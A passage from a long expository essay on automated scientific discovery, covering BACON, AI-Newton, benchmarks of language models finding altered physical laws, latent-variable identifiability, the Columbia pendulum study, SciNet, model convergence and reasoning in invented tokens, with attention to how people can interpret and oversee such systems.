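| Formula for $P$ | Nodes | Typical error on the three planets (years) | Prediction for Saturn (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $D$ | 1 | 3.85 | 9.54 |
| $2.158D$ | 3 | 1.11 | 20.58 |
| $D\sqrt{D}$ | 4 | 0.004 | 29.46 |
| $2.632D - 1.864$ | 5 | 0.20 | 23.24 |
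| $0.245D^2 + 1.062D - 0.307$ | 9 | 0 | 32.16 |

The straight line with an intercept can be discarded because $D\sqrt{D}$ is both simpler and more accurate. Among the other four formulas, going from three nodes to four cuts the error about 300-fold, while adding the last five removes an error of little more than a day. Most people would therefore choose the four-node formula, $D\sqrt{D}$, which is Kepler's law rearranged, and the data for Saturn support that choice.

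PySR can suggest a formula automatically by scoring how much the logarithm of the error falls for each added node. Here that score would pick the wrong formula, because an error of zero makes the score infinite. Any formula of this kind with three free constants can pass through three points exactly, so a perfect fit to so few planets is not evidence that the formula is right.

Heeffer found the same weakness in an early BACON demonstration, which used three invented planets at distances 1, 4 and 9 with periods 1, 8 and 27. A quadratic formula fits them as exactly as Kepler's law. At distance 16, Kepler's law gives a period of 64 and the quadratic gives 69, but the data contained no fourth planet to distinguish them. BACON returned Kepler's law because its rules build products and ratios. The list of permitted operations has a similar influence in modern programs. If the list had included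 neither square roots nor fractional powers, $D\sqrt{D}$ would not have been on the front.

### The objection about given variables

Critics of BACON argued that its designers had done the hard part themselves. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) held that forming a representation of a situation cannot be separated from the rest of thinking, so a model of thought should not start with ready-made representations. Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways to describe them, whereas BACON received two columns of numbers now known to be the right ones.

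In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990), Qin and Simon gave 14 people the planetary figures without saying what they were. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came close. Their methods resembled BACON's, which Qin and Simon count in the program's favour. But Kepler, by his own account, had worked on Brahe's observations for seventeen years. If several people can get from the figures to the law in a laboratory session, that step can't be what took him so long.

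Heeffer makes a similar case about the law of refraction, which relates the sines of the angles at which light enters and leaves a surface. BACON's designers told one version of the program to examine the sines. The main historical data were Ptolemy's. For light passing from air into water, his table fits the formula $r = 0.825\,i - 0.0025\,i^2$ exactly, where $i$ is the angle of incidence and $r$ the angle of refraction, both in degrees. Ptolemy had apparently smoothed his measurements so that each increase in $r$ was half a degree smaller than the one before, and a program working from the table would have discovered this smoothing rule instead of the law of refraction.

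Langley and Zytkow accept that BACON did not retrace the steps of the historical scientists, but argue that it shows simple rules are enough to reach the same laws. This is a fair defence of a more modest claim. The objection also applies to modern methods, since SINDy must be told the state variables and Eureqa was given the pendulum's angles. Units are a powerful guide only for someone who already knows which quantities matter. Kepler did not have the gravitational constant $G$, but given $G$, $D$, $P$ and the Sun's mass $M$, the only combination without units is $GMP^2/D^3$, so his law follows, apart from one constant, without observing any planets.

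Restricting a program to variables that people supply helps with oversight. The program may combine them in strange ways, as in the formula for perovskites, but every symbol in its answer already has a meaning.

### AI-Newton: building concepts across experiments

Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Newton*, describe a program that starts with positions, lengths and times and defines further concepts for itself. It worked on 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and inclined planes, including collisions, swinging weights and orbiting bodies, all with added measurement noise. Each trial has four steps:

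1. Select one experiment and a few existing concepts, favouring choices that have recently been productive or that the program has seldom tried. A time limit keeps early trials to simple experiments and rises when progress stalls.
2. Search for an expression that stays constant or equals zero. If a general law fails in this experiment, try to repair it by adding a simple term.
3. Simplify the results algebraically and remove any law that follows from the others.
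4. Turn conserved quantities into new concepts, and promote a law to a general law if it also holds in several other experiments.

AI-Newton's treatment of mass shows how a program can form a new concept. The program hangs different balls from the same spring and records how far each one stretches it. The stretch depends only on the ball, so the program stores it as a property of that ball, along with the procedure for measuring it. It can also define mass from how fast a ball oscillates on a spring. Physicists call the mass measured by stretch gravitational mass and the mass measured by oscillation inertial mass. AI-Newton found that the two agree numerically and kept only one.

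Step 2 is how laws spread from one experiment to others. In elastic collisions, the program finds that total kinetic energy is conserved. This fails once a spring is involved, so it looks for a term that restores the balance and finds the energy stored in the spring. Further terms cover gravity near the ground and gravity between celestial bodies, and the result is the conservation of energy. Newton's second law develops in the same way. For a ball $i$ moved by springs and gravity, its $x$-component reads

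$$m_i\,a_{i,x} = -\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\big(V_k + V_g\big)$$

where $m_i$ is the ball's mass, $x_i$ is its position along the $x$-axis, $a_{i,x}$ is its acceleration in that direction, and $V_k$ and $V_g$ are the energies of the springs and of gravity. For a ball on a slope attached to a spring, the full equation in terms of positions and angles is several times longer. A direct search would struggle to find it, but AI-Newton can derive it from the general law. In runs of up to 1,200 trials the program found about 90 concepts and 50 general laws on average, including the law of gravitation and the conservation of momentum. The order of discovery varied from run to run.

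The paper's subtitle claims that this happened "without prior physical knowledge", which is too strong. Fang and colleagues gave the program types of object (ball, spring, clock), coordinates for the balls and lengths for the springs. The language included arithmetic, powers and derivatives, a ready-made form for properties that belong to an object, and two forms of law, "is conserved" and "is zero". People also designed the experiments and described their geometry. Classifying things as balls already assumes that they share properties worth measuring, and conservation is one of the main ideas of physics. For AI-Newton, then, the old objection fails for mass and energy but still holds for position, object and conservation.

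By design, each of its new concepts can be expanded into a definition based on positions, lengths, times and measuring procedures, so a person can work out what it means even if it has no name. The Columbia pendulum program started from video, with no list of objects, and had no such definitions.

### Tests with unfamiliar laws

A language model that returns Kepler's law may have remembered it rather than found it in the data. Several research groups have therefore built tests around laws that no textbook contains. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses 22 simulated worlds. In some, for example, a force fades unusually fast with distance, reverses direction periodically or comes from invisible particles. The agent is told only that the physics may differ from ours. It can run up to 16 rounds of experiments. In each round, it sets the starting positions and speeds of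 test particles, and in some worlds their charges or masses, then sees their later motion with 5% noise. Finally, it submits a program that predicts motion, along with a written explanation.

To pass a world, a model must predict the particles' paths with a squared error below a tenth of their natural variation, and its explanation must score at least 0.9 out of 1. Another language model scores the explanation using a guide that experts wrote for each world. In tests published in May 2026, eleven models attempted every world five times. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 26% of worlds on an average attempt and 50% at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 22% on an average attempt and 36% at least once, although it had the lowest prediction error. Its explanations stopped improving after about four rounds while its predictions kept improving, which suggests that it was refining an early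 idea instead of reconsidering it.

Accurate predictions sometimes came with the wrong concept. In one world, the force weakens with distance more slowly than physicists would expect. Qwen3.5 submitted an inverse-square law, which predicted the test paths almost perfectly because the two laws gave nearly the same motion over the distances tested. Its explanation received half marks. In the world with the reversing force, one run of Claude Opus 4.7 observed the particles for long enough to detect the reversal. Another run chose shorter and shorter observation times, detected only a steady pull, and confidently submitted a law without a reversal.

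The strongest agents failed most consistently on worlds with several hidden kinds of particle, invisible matter or extra dimensions. These worlds require an agent to add new variables, which BACON's critics had called hard and which was still hard for language models in spring 2026. One weakness of the scoring is that the judge was a Claude model, though it rated GPT-5.5's explanations above those of Claude Opus 4.7 when both had fewer rounds. Another is that people designed every world, so each has an explanation that physicists can put into words. A good score shows that an agent can handle unfamiliar laws, but an agent that thought in non-standard variables might do badly with this judge.

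*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, autumn 2026) tested fourteen newer models on 118 problems from current research. To measure recall, the researchers first gave the models only the names of the inputs and output. All fourteen could write down the published formula for 11 problems, and none could for 46. The researchers then hid a new variant of each formula in a simulator that the models could query. GPT-6 recovered the complete variant in 42% of all problems and in 39% of the 46 whose published formula no model had recalled, so its success owed little to recall. On a variant of the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a substance absorbs light, all fourteen models found the textbook part but missed the addition.

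Huang and colleagues also had the models fit formulas to real data, and checked the results against the scientific constraints of each problem. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in accuracy, the more accurate one was also the more scientifically valid only 54% of the time, counting ties as half, which is barely above chance. In one nuclear physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that does not exist. The models were also poor at choosing among candidate formulas, which Eureqa and PySR leave to people. When asked to pick the best of five of its own formulas, GPT-5.4-mini 60% of the time chose one that another matched or beat on both accuracy and validity.

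Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *SciGame*, paired real laws with altered versions. With four observations and no list of candidates, GPT-6 Astra found the exact formula in 67% of runs on classic laws, but neither it nor any of the eight other models found it for the altered versions. On laws from papers published after April 2026, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 21% of runs with the originals and 10% with the altered versions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiar knowledge keeps models from accepting an altered law. This is only part of the explanation, because GPT-6 Astra identified the altered law in 88% of runs when it was given both versions of each classic law and had to choose. Proposing the altered law seems to be the greater difficulty. The scoring is also strict, because a formula that predicts well but has a different form counts as a failure, and strong models often submitted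 polynomials of this kind.

These two tests name the relevant quantities in advance. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, gave models a simulated room of balls and boxes but no task. They altered one law in each of 14 versions of the room, for example by making heavier objects fall more slowly. GPT-6 Astra identified the altered law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of runs, and the other eleven models never did. GPT-6 Astra's rate rose to 28.6% when it was given an explicit task and a clue. In one room, a force drove a red ball north but paused for a while after any push. GPT-6 Astra noticed the ball's delayed restart and dropped its plans so it could investigate. Gemini 3.7 Flash recorded a similar restart but carried on with its planned tests.

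The researchers also included a room with ordinary physics. There, a separate AI judge rejected 36% of the models' reports for claiming laws that did not exist or giving explanations the evidence did not support. One model concluded that a grey floor tile had less friction because a ball rolled further on it, but the ball had already been moving before the push.

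## Why a machine's variables can differ from ours

A program that starts from raw measurements, such as video, has to compute its own variables, and many sets of variables usually fit the measurements equally well. The textbook variables are one such set, and the data alone often give no reason to prefer them.

### One motion, several sets of variables

Let $z$ stand for a complete list of state variables that change according to the law

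$$\frac{dz}{dt} = f(z)$$

Now relabel them as $w = h(z)$, where $h$ is smooth and invertible, so that every $z$ gives exactly one $w$ and the other way round. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = Dh(z)\,f(z), \qquad \text{with } z = h^{-1}(w)$$

where $Dh$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of $h$. The right-hand side depends only on $w$, so this is a law too. Anyone can convert a starting state from $z$ to $w$, run the new law for an hour, convert back, and get exactly what the old law gives. No measurement can favour one law over the other, so accuracy alone can't choose between them.

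A weight on a spring makes this concrete. In units where the mass and the stiffness are both 1, its position $x$ and velocity $v$ obey

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = v, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = -x$$

Define new variables $u = x + v^3$ and $w = v$. This is invertible, because $x = u - w^3$. Differentiating $u$ gives $dx/dt + 3v^2\,dv/dt$, so the law becomes

$$\frac{du}{dt} = w - 3w^2(u - w^3), \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = -(u - w^3)$$

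It is just as accurate and much harder to read. Other variables make the law simpler than the original. Let $r$ be the amplitude of the swing and $\varphi$ its phase, with $x = r\cos\varphi$ and $v = -r\sin\varphi$. Then

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = 0, \qquad \frac{d\varphi}{dt} = 1$$

The table follows a quarter of a swing in all three sets, starting from rest at $x = 1$.

| Time | $x$ | $v$ | $u$ | $w$ | $r$ | $\varphi$ |
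|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.785 | 0.707 | −0.707 | 0.354 | −0.707 | 1 | 0.785 |
| 1.571 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.571 |

A physicist who saw $u$ written out would object that it adds a length to the cube of a speed, which needs an arbitrary constant to make the units agree. But a network that works on pixels attaches no units to its internal numbers, so the mismatch isn't visible.

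Choosing the simplest law doesn't settle which variables to use either, because a preference for simplicity has to count the translation back to measurements as well as the law. Amplitude and phase give a trivial law partly because they move the difficulty into that translation, which needs a cosine to recover the weight's measurable position. The phase also has no value when the weight hangs still. The flow-box theorem, a standard result on differential equations, generalises this. Near any state in which a system is changing, some choice of variables makes one rise at a constant rate while all the others stay fixed.

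Some features stay the same under every relabelling. The weight on the spring always needs two variables, takes $2\pi$ units of time to complete a swing, and has a conserved quantity. In the awkward variables this quantity is $(u - w^3)^2 + w^2$, which equals $x^2 + v^2$. Two people whose programs use different variables can still compare these features.

New state variables can replace familiar ones only if the familiar ones can be recovered from them, and this condition is easy to violate. Chen and colleagues suggest kinetic and potential energy as alternative state variables for a single pendulum. But a pendulum 20 degrees to the left has the same potential energy as one 20 degrees to the right, and its kinetic energy doesn't depend on the direction of its swing. Up to four states share the same pair of energies, so the energies can't replace the angle and angular velocity without extra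 information.

People also keep variables for reasons that have little to do with fitting a particular set of data. Engineers estimate how well a fluid in a pipe carries heat with the Dittus–Boelter formula, $\mathrm{Nu} = 0.023\,\mathrm{Re}^{0.8}\,\mathrm{Pr}^{0.4}$. Here $\mathrm{Nu}$, the Nusselt number, measures the heat transfer, $\mathrm{Re} = Ud/\nu$ is the Reynolds number and $\mathrm{Pr} = \nu/\kappa$ is the Prandtl number, where $U$ is the flow speed, $d$ the pipe's diameter, $\nu$ the fluid's viscosity and $\kappa$ its thermal diffusivity. Substituting these gives

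$$\mathrm{Nu} = 0.023\left(\frac{Ud}{\sqrt{\nu\kappa}}\right)^{0.8}$$

so one combination does the work of two. Barletta, Trezza and Chiavazzo (2024), in *Learning effective good variables from physical data*, used the formula to test a program that looks for groups of quantities that act as a single variable. They note that any two or three of the four quantities form such a group. A program that tried to use as few variables as possible would have no reason to return Re and Pr. Engineers keep them because each is useful elsewhere: Re indicates whether a flow is smooth or turbulent, and Pr compares how quickly momentum and heat spread through the fluid.

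### When data can single out the hidden variables

Statisticians study this problem under the name of identifiability. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, define a model as identifiable if different parameters $\theta$ always produce different distributions of data:

$$P_{\theta_1} = P_{\theta_2} \;\Rightarrow\; \theta_1 = \theta_2$$

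One example is a simulated coin. A computer draws a hidden number from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and prints "heads" if the number is positive. Only the ratio $\mu/\sigma$ affects the chance of heads. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads 69% of the time, and so does a mean of 3 with a standard deviation of 6. Someone who sees only the tosses can't distinguish these two settings, however many tosses they see.

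The same problem arises with latent (hidden) variables. Suppose two hidden variables $s_1$ and $s_2$ are independent and each follows a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). Then $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(s_1-s_2)/\sqrt{2}$ are also independent and follow the same distribution. A program given only mixtures of the hidden variables can't determine which pair produced them.

Independent component analysis (ICA) avoids this when the mixing is linear and the hidden variables are not Gaussian. A sum of independent variables is generally closer to Gaussian than the individual variables are, so the method searches for the combinations furthest from Gaussian. It recovers the original variables except for their order, sign and scale.

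When the mixing is nonlinear, this no longer works. *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021) cites a 1999 proof by Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen that the problem then has infinitely many solutions with no simple relation to one another. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a related result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any two or more independent hidden variables with a smooth enough distribution, infinitely many invertible transformations leave that distribution unchanged but make every new variable depend on every old one. A program that has only the measurements therefore can't determine whether it has found the separate variables or a thorough mixture of them.

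Extra assumptions can restore uniqueness. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) adds an observed auxiliary variable, such as the time of each measurement or the recent history of the signal. A network learns to distinguish real pairings of data and auxiliary variable from shuffled ones. It can recover the hidden variables if they are independent once the auxiliary variable is known, and if the auxiliary variable changes their distributions in varied enough ways. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) restricts the mixing instead of adding an auxiliary variable, roughly by assuming that each hidden variable affects only some of the measurements.

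These guarantees have limits. Most of them recover each variable only up to an invertible transformation of its own, so a program might return the cube of a temperature. Plotting the program's variable against temperature would reveal this, so the problem is mild. A more practical problem is that the main guarantees for auxiliary variables hold only as the amount of data tends to infinity. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that users therefore can't tell from them how much data is enough. The independence requirement also fits some sciences badly. In a swinging pendulum, the angle and the angular velocity continually drive each other, so theorems about separate sources don't directly apply.

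Locatello and colleagues also ran experiments, training more than 12,000 networks on seven sets of simple images with six methods meant to separate factors such as an object's shape, position and colour. They varied the strength of each method's main penalty and repeated every combination from 50 random starting points. The random start and the settings mattered more than the choice of method. Without labels giving the true factors, the researchers could not pick out the networks that had separated them well. An overseer who trains a hundred networks hoping to keep the most readable one therefore needs to know the right concepts already, at least for some of the data. Locatello and colleagues say the task may still be possible, since real data may have structure that a well-chosen assumption can exploit, and they ask researchers to state those assumptions openly.

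### The Columbia pendulum study

The Columbia researchers made few assumptions of this kind. They collected videos of nine systems: an object moving in a circle, a single pendulum, a rigid double pendulum, an elastic double pendulum, a swinging stick, a chemical reaction-diffusion pattern, a lava lamp, an "air dancer" (the inflatable figure outside car dealers) and a fire.

Each video frame holds 49,152 numbers but can't fully describe a pendulum, because one frame doesn't show how fast the arms are moving. The first network therefore receives two consecutive frames, compresses them into a code of 8,192 or 64 numbers, and predicts the next two frames. When the researchers tried to shrink this code directly to the few numbers they wanted, the predictions failed, so they first estimated how many variables the system needed and then compressed the code further.

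The number they wanted is the intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of independent variables that fully describes a system's state. It can be read from how crowded the codes are. If points spread evenly along a line, doubling the distance from one of them doubles the number of neighbours within reach. On a surface the number goes up four times, and in $m$ dimensions it goes up $2^m$ times. The Levina–Bickel method turns this into an estimate:

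$$\hat m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\frac{1}{k-2}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{T_k(i)}{T_j(i)}\right]^{-1}$$

Here $N$ is the number of codes, $T_j(i)$ is the distance from code $i$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbour, and $k$ is the number of neighbours considered. If the points followed the rule exactly, $T_j$ would be proportional to $j^{1/m}$, and with $k = 10$ the formula would return $1.01m$. (The preprint prints the formula without the reciprocal, but then the estimate would fall as the dimension rose.)

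The study reports the textbook answers of 4 variables for the rigid double pendulum and 6 for the elastic one, which can also stretch. But the raw estimate for the rigid pendulum was 4.7, which ordinary rounding would have made 5. Chen and colleagues rounded every estimate to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs. That is sound mechanics, but it relies on human knowledge of what kind of variables to expect. The rule is harder to justify for systems where nobody knew the answer. Columbia Engineering gives 8 variables for the air dancer, 8 for the lava lamp and 24 for the fire, and it isn't obvious that the important quantities in a flame come in pairs. The ranking is plausible, but the exact figures deserve less trust than those for the pendulums.

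A second network then compressed the codes to the chosen number of variables. To find out what the variables contained, the researchers trained a small additional network to compute known quantities from them, using labels for 30% of the data. The table gives the errors for the rigid double pendulum. For comparison, it includes principal component analysis, a simpler method that reduces the first network's codes to four numbers by keeping the four directions in which the codes vary most.

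| Known quantity | Error from the four learned variables | Error from four components of the 64-number code | Error from four components of the 8,192-number code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of first arm | 10.3° | 16.9° | 29.2° |
| Angle of second arm | 10.2° | 16.9° | 45.7° |
| Angular velocity of first arm | 88°/s | 197°/s | 164°/s |
| Angular velocity of second arm | 127°/s | 322°/s | 380°/s |
| Energy | 0.06 J | 0.10 J | 0.11 J |

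The learned variables did better on every quantity. For a single pendulum, the errors were 6.2° for angle and 43°/s for angular velocity. So the learned variables contain a good deal of information about angles and velocities, though an error of ten degrees is far from an exact translation.

The researchers could not name two of the four variables. Boyuan Chen, who led the work, said the team had tried angular and linear velocities, kinetic and potential energies, and various combinations. This is compatible with the table, which shows how well all four variables *together* determine each known quantity. The team was trying to match each variable *alone* to a known quantity. In the spring example, $u$ and $w$ together give the position exactly, but a plot of $u$ alone would match nothing in a textbook. One would therefore expect an ordinary relabelling of the angles and velocities to leave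 some variables unnamed. The variables changed at every restart while their number did not, which also suggests relabelling. The study gives no reason to think that the pendulum has physics beyond the textbook's, although Columbia Engineering headed its account "Roboticists Discover Alternative Physics".

In practice, the choice of variables affected the forecasts. Laws rewritten in different variables are equivalent only when they are exact, and a trained network makes small errors that build up when it feeds its predictions back in as inputs. Forecasts that passed through the 8,192-number or 64-number code soon blurred or turned into plain background. Those that passed through the four learned variables stayed recognisable for much longer, although they were less accurate over a single step. The best results came from taking several steps in the larger code followed by one through the four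 variables.

The usual score, the average error per pixel, hid much of this difference. A blank background could score better than a clear picture of a pendulum in slightly the wrong place. The researchers instead checked whether they could still measure the pendulum's arms in each predicted frame, but this works only for systems people already know how to measure. For other systems, they trained another network to predict how the learned variables change, and treated departures from its predictions as a sign of error. On the pendulums, this second check agreed closely with the direct one.

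### How a simple assumption can recover familiar variables

SciNet, a neural network from ETH Zürich, arrived at variables that people recognise. Iten, Metger and colleagues modelled it on a physicist who summarises observations and then answers questions from the summary alone (*Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, 2020). One part of the network compresses the observations into a few latent variables, and another uses them to answer a question, such as where a particle will be at a later time.

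In the best-known test, SciNet received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and had to predict them for later weeks. The data were 3,665 weekly observations covering Copernicus's lifetime, simulated with circular orbits. The researchers let the two latent variables change only by a fixed amount at each step. After training, both variables were linear combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the *Sun*.

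The restriction explains most of this. A planet on a circular orbit advances around the Sun by the same angle every week. Mars's direction as seen from Earth can't follow the permitted rule, because Mars appears to speed up, slow down and sometimes move backwards. The angles around the Sun and any linear combination of them do follow it, so the restriction didn't require the network to separate Earth's angle from Mars's. Using these angles is like describing a spring by its phase instead of its position and velocity. Mars's real orbit is an ellipse, on which its angle around the Sun does not advance evenly. With real data, the same restriction would push the network towards what astronomers call the mean anomaly, an angle that advances steadily.

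SciNet also separated the frequency of a damped pendulum from its damping. Iten and colleagues had asked for statistically independent latent variables and had generated data in which frequency and damping varied independently. They acknowledge that the result depends on these choices, writing that what makes a representation good is "a choice we have to make" and that their textbook results assume uncorrelated sampling.

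Their quantum tests needed less of this help because the researchers only wanted to find how many variables SciNet needed. They added latent variables until its error stopped falling. This took two for one quantum bit and six for a pair, which are the numbers of independent quantities in the accepted theory. When there were too few measurements to determine the quantum state, the error stayed high however many latent variables they added. An overseer could treat an error that stays high in this way as a warning that the data are incomplete.

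People can also steer a network more deliberately by training it directly on human judgements of which variables feel natural. Iten and colleagues expect that harder problems may lead to entirely new representations, and say that extracting human insight from them is still difficult.

### Do separately trained models agree?

The freedom to relabel would matter less if networks trained separately on the same science settled on the same internal description. *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?* (Fu, Liu and Tegmark, 2025) tests whether they do, using networks called MASS. Each network receives positions and velocities and learns one function $S$ for each physical system. It then predicts acceleration from a weighted sum of 172 terms built from $S$, its derivatives and the inputs. The networks differ only in their random starting weights.

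A spring's acceleration is $-x$, but one network spread this over 42 terms. Most of them rose and fell together, so they amounted to nearly the same theory repeated many times. Fu and colleagues then reduced the terms in each of 50 networks to their main common pattern. These patterns were strongly correlated across networks, and the researchers concluded that two AI scientists do agree. The correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the terms in every accurate network have to add up to the same acceleration, so their main pattern will tend to follow the acceleration whatever theory the network uses.

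Physicists can derive the motion of a system from its Hamiltonian, which in simple cases is kinetic energy plus potential energy, or from its Lagrangian, which is kinetic minus potential. The researchers checked which of these the learned $S$ more closely resembled. After training on a spring alone or a spring and a pendulum, more than 90% of the networks had an $S$ closer to the Hamiltonian. As the researchers added gravity, a relativistic spring and two invented systems, $S$ shifted towards the Lagrangian. For a double pendulum, the Lagrangian accounted for 97% of the variation they tested and the Hamiltonian for 73%. For the relativistic spring, both figures were above 99.9%, so the test barely distinguished between the two.

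More varied data therefore narrowed the range of theories, as it does in human science. But the input variables probably influenced which theory the networks learned. Fu and colleagues point out that a Lagrangian works directly with positions and velocities, which they supplied, while a Hamiltonian needs a suitably defined momentum. They also sorted theories into only two categories, based on whether the two energies entered $S$ with the same sign or opposite signs, so a third kind of theory would have been placed in one of them. The networks' random starts still affected the results. Some networks that had learned the spring failed on the pendulum, and others failed only when gravity or relativity was introduced.

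*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives broader evidence from larger models. It compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some read chemical formulas written as text, others read the positions of atoms in space, and a few were general language models. The researchers gave different models the same structures and checked, among other things, whether structures that were close together in one model's internal code were also close together in another's.

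Models with very different inputs produced surprisingly similar codes. The better a model predicted a material's energy, the more its codes resembled those of the best model. Estimates of intrinsic dimension were also similar across models, at about 5 for a collection of small molecules near their resting shapes and about 10 for a more varied collection of materials. One exception, MACE-OFF, predicted small molecules well but organised them differently from the other strong models. Edamadaka and colleagues suspect that it is too specialised, since a leading model with a more typical code did much better on a broader test. A model can evidently be accurate on familiar inputs and still represent them in an unusual way, as is also true of the orbit-predicting transformer in the next section.

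Agreement between models was a poor sign of quality on unfamiliar inputs. When the researchers gave models trained on materials a set of large molecules unlike their training data, nearly all the models performed badly yet agreed closely, because their codes had lost much of the same information. On familiar materials, by contrast, it was the weak models that differed from one another. Before treating agreement as confirmation, an overseer should check that the case falls within the range of the models' training data. Even then, the agreement is not fully independent, because models trained on the same data tended to resemble each other more than models with the same design did.

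Two models that converge in this way can place the same molecules near each other and still use different individual variables, just as rotating a map changes the coordinates of each place but not which places are close together. Edamadaka and colleagues compared the overall arrangement of the codes and did not test whether individual variables matched across models or had names in chemistry. Their results make it more likely that one good translation into human terms would carry over to other strong models, but don't make that translation easier to find.

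### Reasoning in invented tokens

Some authors suggest that language models are also developing concepts of their own. In *Quo Vadis?*, Jedlička writes that recent research points to abstract concepts that are "not immediately transparent to human observers". The main source is *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026), which is about making language models run more efficiently.

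A language model often answers better if it first writes out its reasoning, but long reasoning takes a lot of computation. Ramji and colleagues gave models 64 new tokens (units of text) with no meaning and trained them to write a short string of these instead. During the first phase of training, the model could consult a written solution while processing the new tokens. It then had to produce the answer from only the question and the tokens, so it could use information from the solution only if the tokens carried it. Later phases removed the written solution and rewarded strings that led to good answers.

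On a set of 500 mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way got 90.8% right using an average of 144 tokens per problem, including the answer. The same model trained to reason in words got 92.6% right using an average of 1,671 tokens. Shuffling the order of the invented tokens cut accuracy by about eight points, to roughly the level the model had before any of this training. The model came to use a few of the invented tokens very often and most of them rarely, which resembles word frequencies in human languages.

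So the tokens carry information that the model uses, but the study does not identify a concept behind any of them, which Ramji and colleagues leave to future work. Uneven frequencies like the tokens' are also common in many things besides language. The paper's example is a school problem about a car that drives out at 60 km/h, rests, and returns at 80 km/h. A model that solves it in invented tokens may well be using distance, speed and time. Jedlička's description therefore goes further than the evidence, which shows an unfamiliar notation rather than unfamiliar variables. The notation is still a problem for anyone who oversees a discovery system by reading its reasoning. Ramji and colleagues suggest that overseers could monitor the tokens, since they are few and appear in a fixed place, but someone would first have to work out what they stand for.

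## Accurate models that people could not interpret

When people cannot interpret an accurate model, they sometimes work out later what it had found. In other cases the finding still works and nobody can explain why. The accuracy of some other models depends on something that stops helping once the task changes.

### Findings that people came to understand

Many biologists believed that a cell divides once it passes a certain size. Xavier Trepat's group in Barcelona suspected that more was involved, and had measured the shapes of cells, the forces on them and a dozen other characteristics. In 2017 Roger Guimerà and Marta Sales-Pardo ran their equation-finding program on these data. Within minutes it returned a formula that predicted division ten times more accurately than size or any other single characteristic, according to Quanta Magazine's *Powerful ‘Machine Scientists’ Distill the Laws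 of Physics From Raw Data* (2022). The formula multiplies a cell's size by how hard its neighbours squeeze it. The product has units of energy, so the researchers could interpret it physically.

The researchers had more trouble saying where the idea came from. Guimerà recalls thinking that no reviewer would accept an answer from an algorithm. They therefore tested hundreds of pairs of variables by hand, arrived at the same product as the program, and published it in 2018 without mentioning the program. The biology may be sound, but readers could not have known how the idea arose.

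Computer-generated designs for gravitational-wave detectors, which use lasers to measure tiny changes in the distance between mirrors, took longer to understand. Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari wrote a program called Urania that designs detectors by adjusting a large network of simulated lasers, mirrors and other parts. They published its results in *Physical Review X* in 2025. In simulations, many of its designs beat the best realistic human design, and the largest gain would let astronomers observe up to 50 times the volume of space. Nobody has built these detectors. The researchers worked out the physical ideas behind some of the best designs and released 50 designs for others to study.

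Adhikari has told journalists that early designs looked alien to his team. One contained an extra three-kilometre ring for the light, and the team took months to understand its purpose. It appeared to reduce quantum noise using a method that Russian theorists had described decades earlier but nobody had tried. This account comes from interviews, but it illustrates how experts can fail to recognise a known idea in a machine's output.

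### Findings that still lack an explanation

The accurate but unexplained biological equation mentioned earlier came from Eureqa, the evolutionary search program. Gürol Süel, then a biologist at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center, sent Hod Lipson measurements of how quantities inside single bacterial cells rise and fall over time. In Radiolab's *Limits of Science* (2010), Süel said the program almost immediately returned two equations describing the data. Lipson said the equations also accounted for new data, but that he and Süel did not understand them and could not publish an equation without explaining it. Süel thought they were close to an explanation.

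Süel probably understood the symbols in the equations, because Eureqa combines quantities that its users supply. He lacked a mechanism, a reason why one quantity should fall when another rises. The evidence is thin. A later article, Science News' *Software Scientist*, mentions one equation instead of two and describes it as simpler than the one Süel had worked out. Neither account gives an accuracy figure, and no paper on the equations seems to have followed, so the case rests on what the two scientists said at the time.

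Süel's equations may have had no meaning to find, because they may have been two of many that fitted the data about as well. When Guimerà and Sales-Pardo used Eureqa, they found that a slight change in the data could make it return a completely different formula. Partly to fix this, they built their own program, which scores a formula by how far it compresses the data. It too sometimes returned several equally good formulas, which they traced to noise. *Uncovering the limits of model discovery* describes an abrupt transition at a certain level of noise, beyond which many formulas are as plausible as the true one and no program can pick it out. Measurements on single cells, like Süel's, tend to be noisy.

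Eureqa did better on simulated yeast data. Lipson's group generated the data from seven known equations for how yeast processes sugar, added random error, and ran the program on it. Eureqa recovered all seven equations. Jerry Jenkins, one of the biologists who had supplied them, first checked a term that is very hard to estimate in practice. Science News quotes him as saying, "They had nailed it." He could recognise the term because he already knew what it should look like, whereas Süel had no known answer to compare with.

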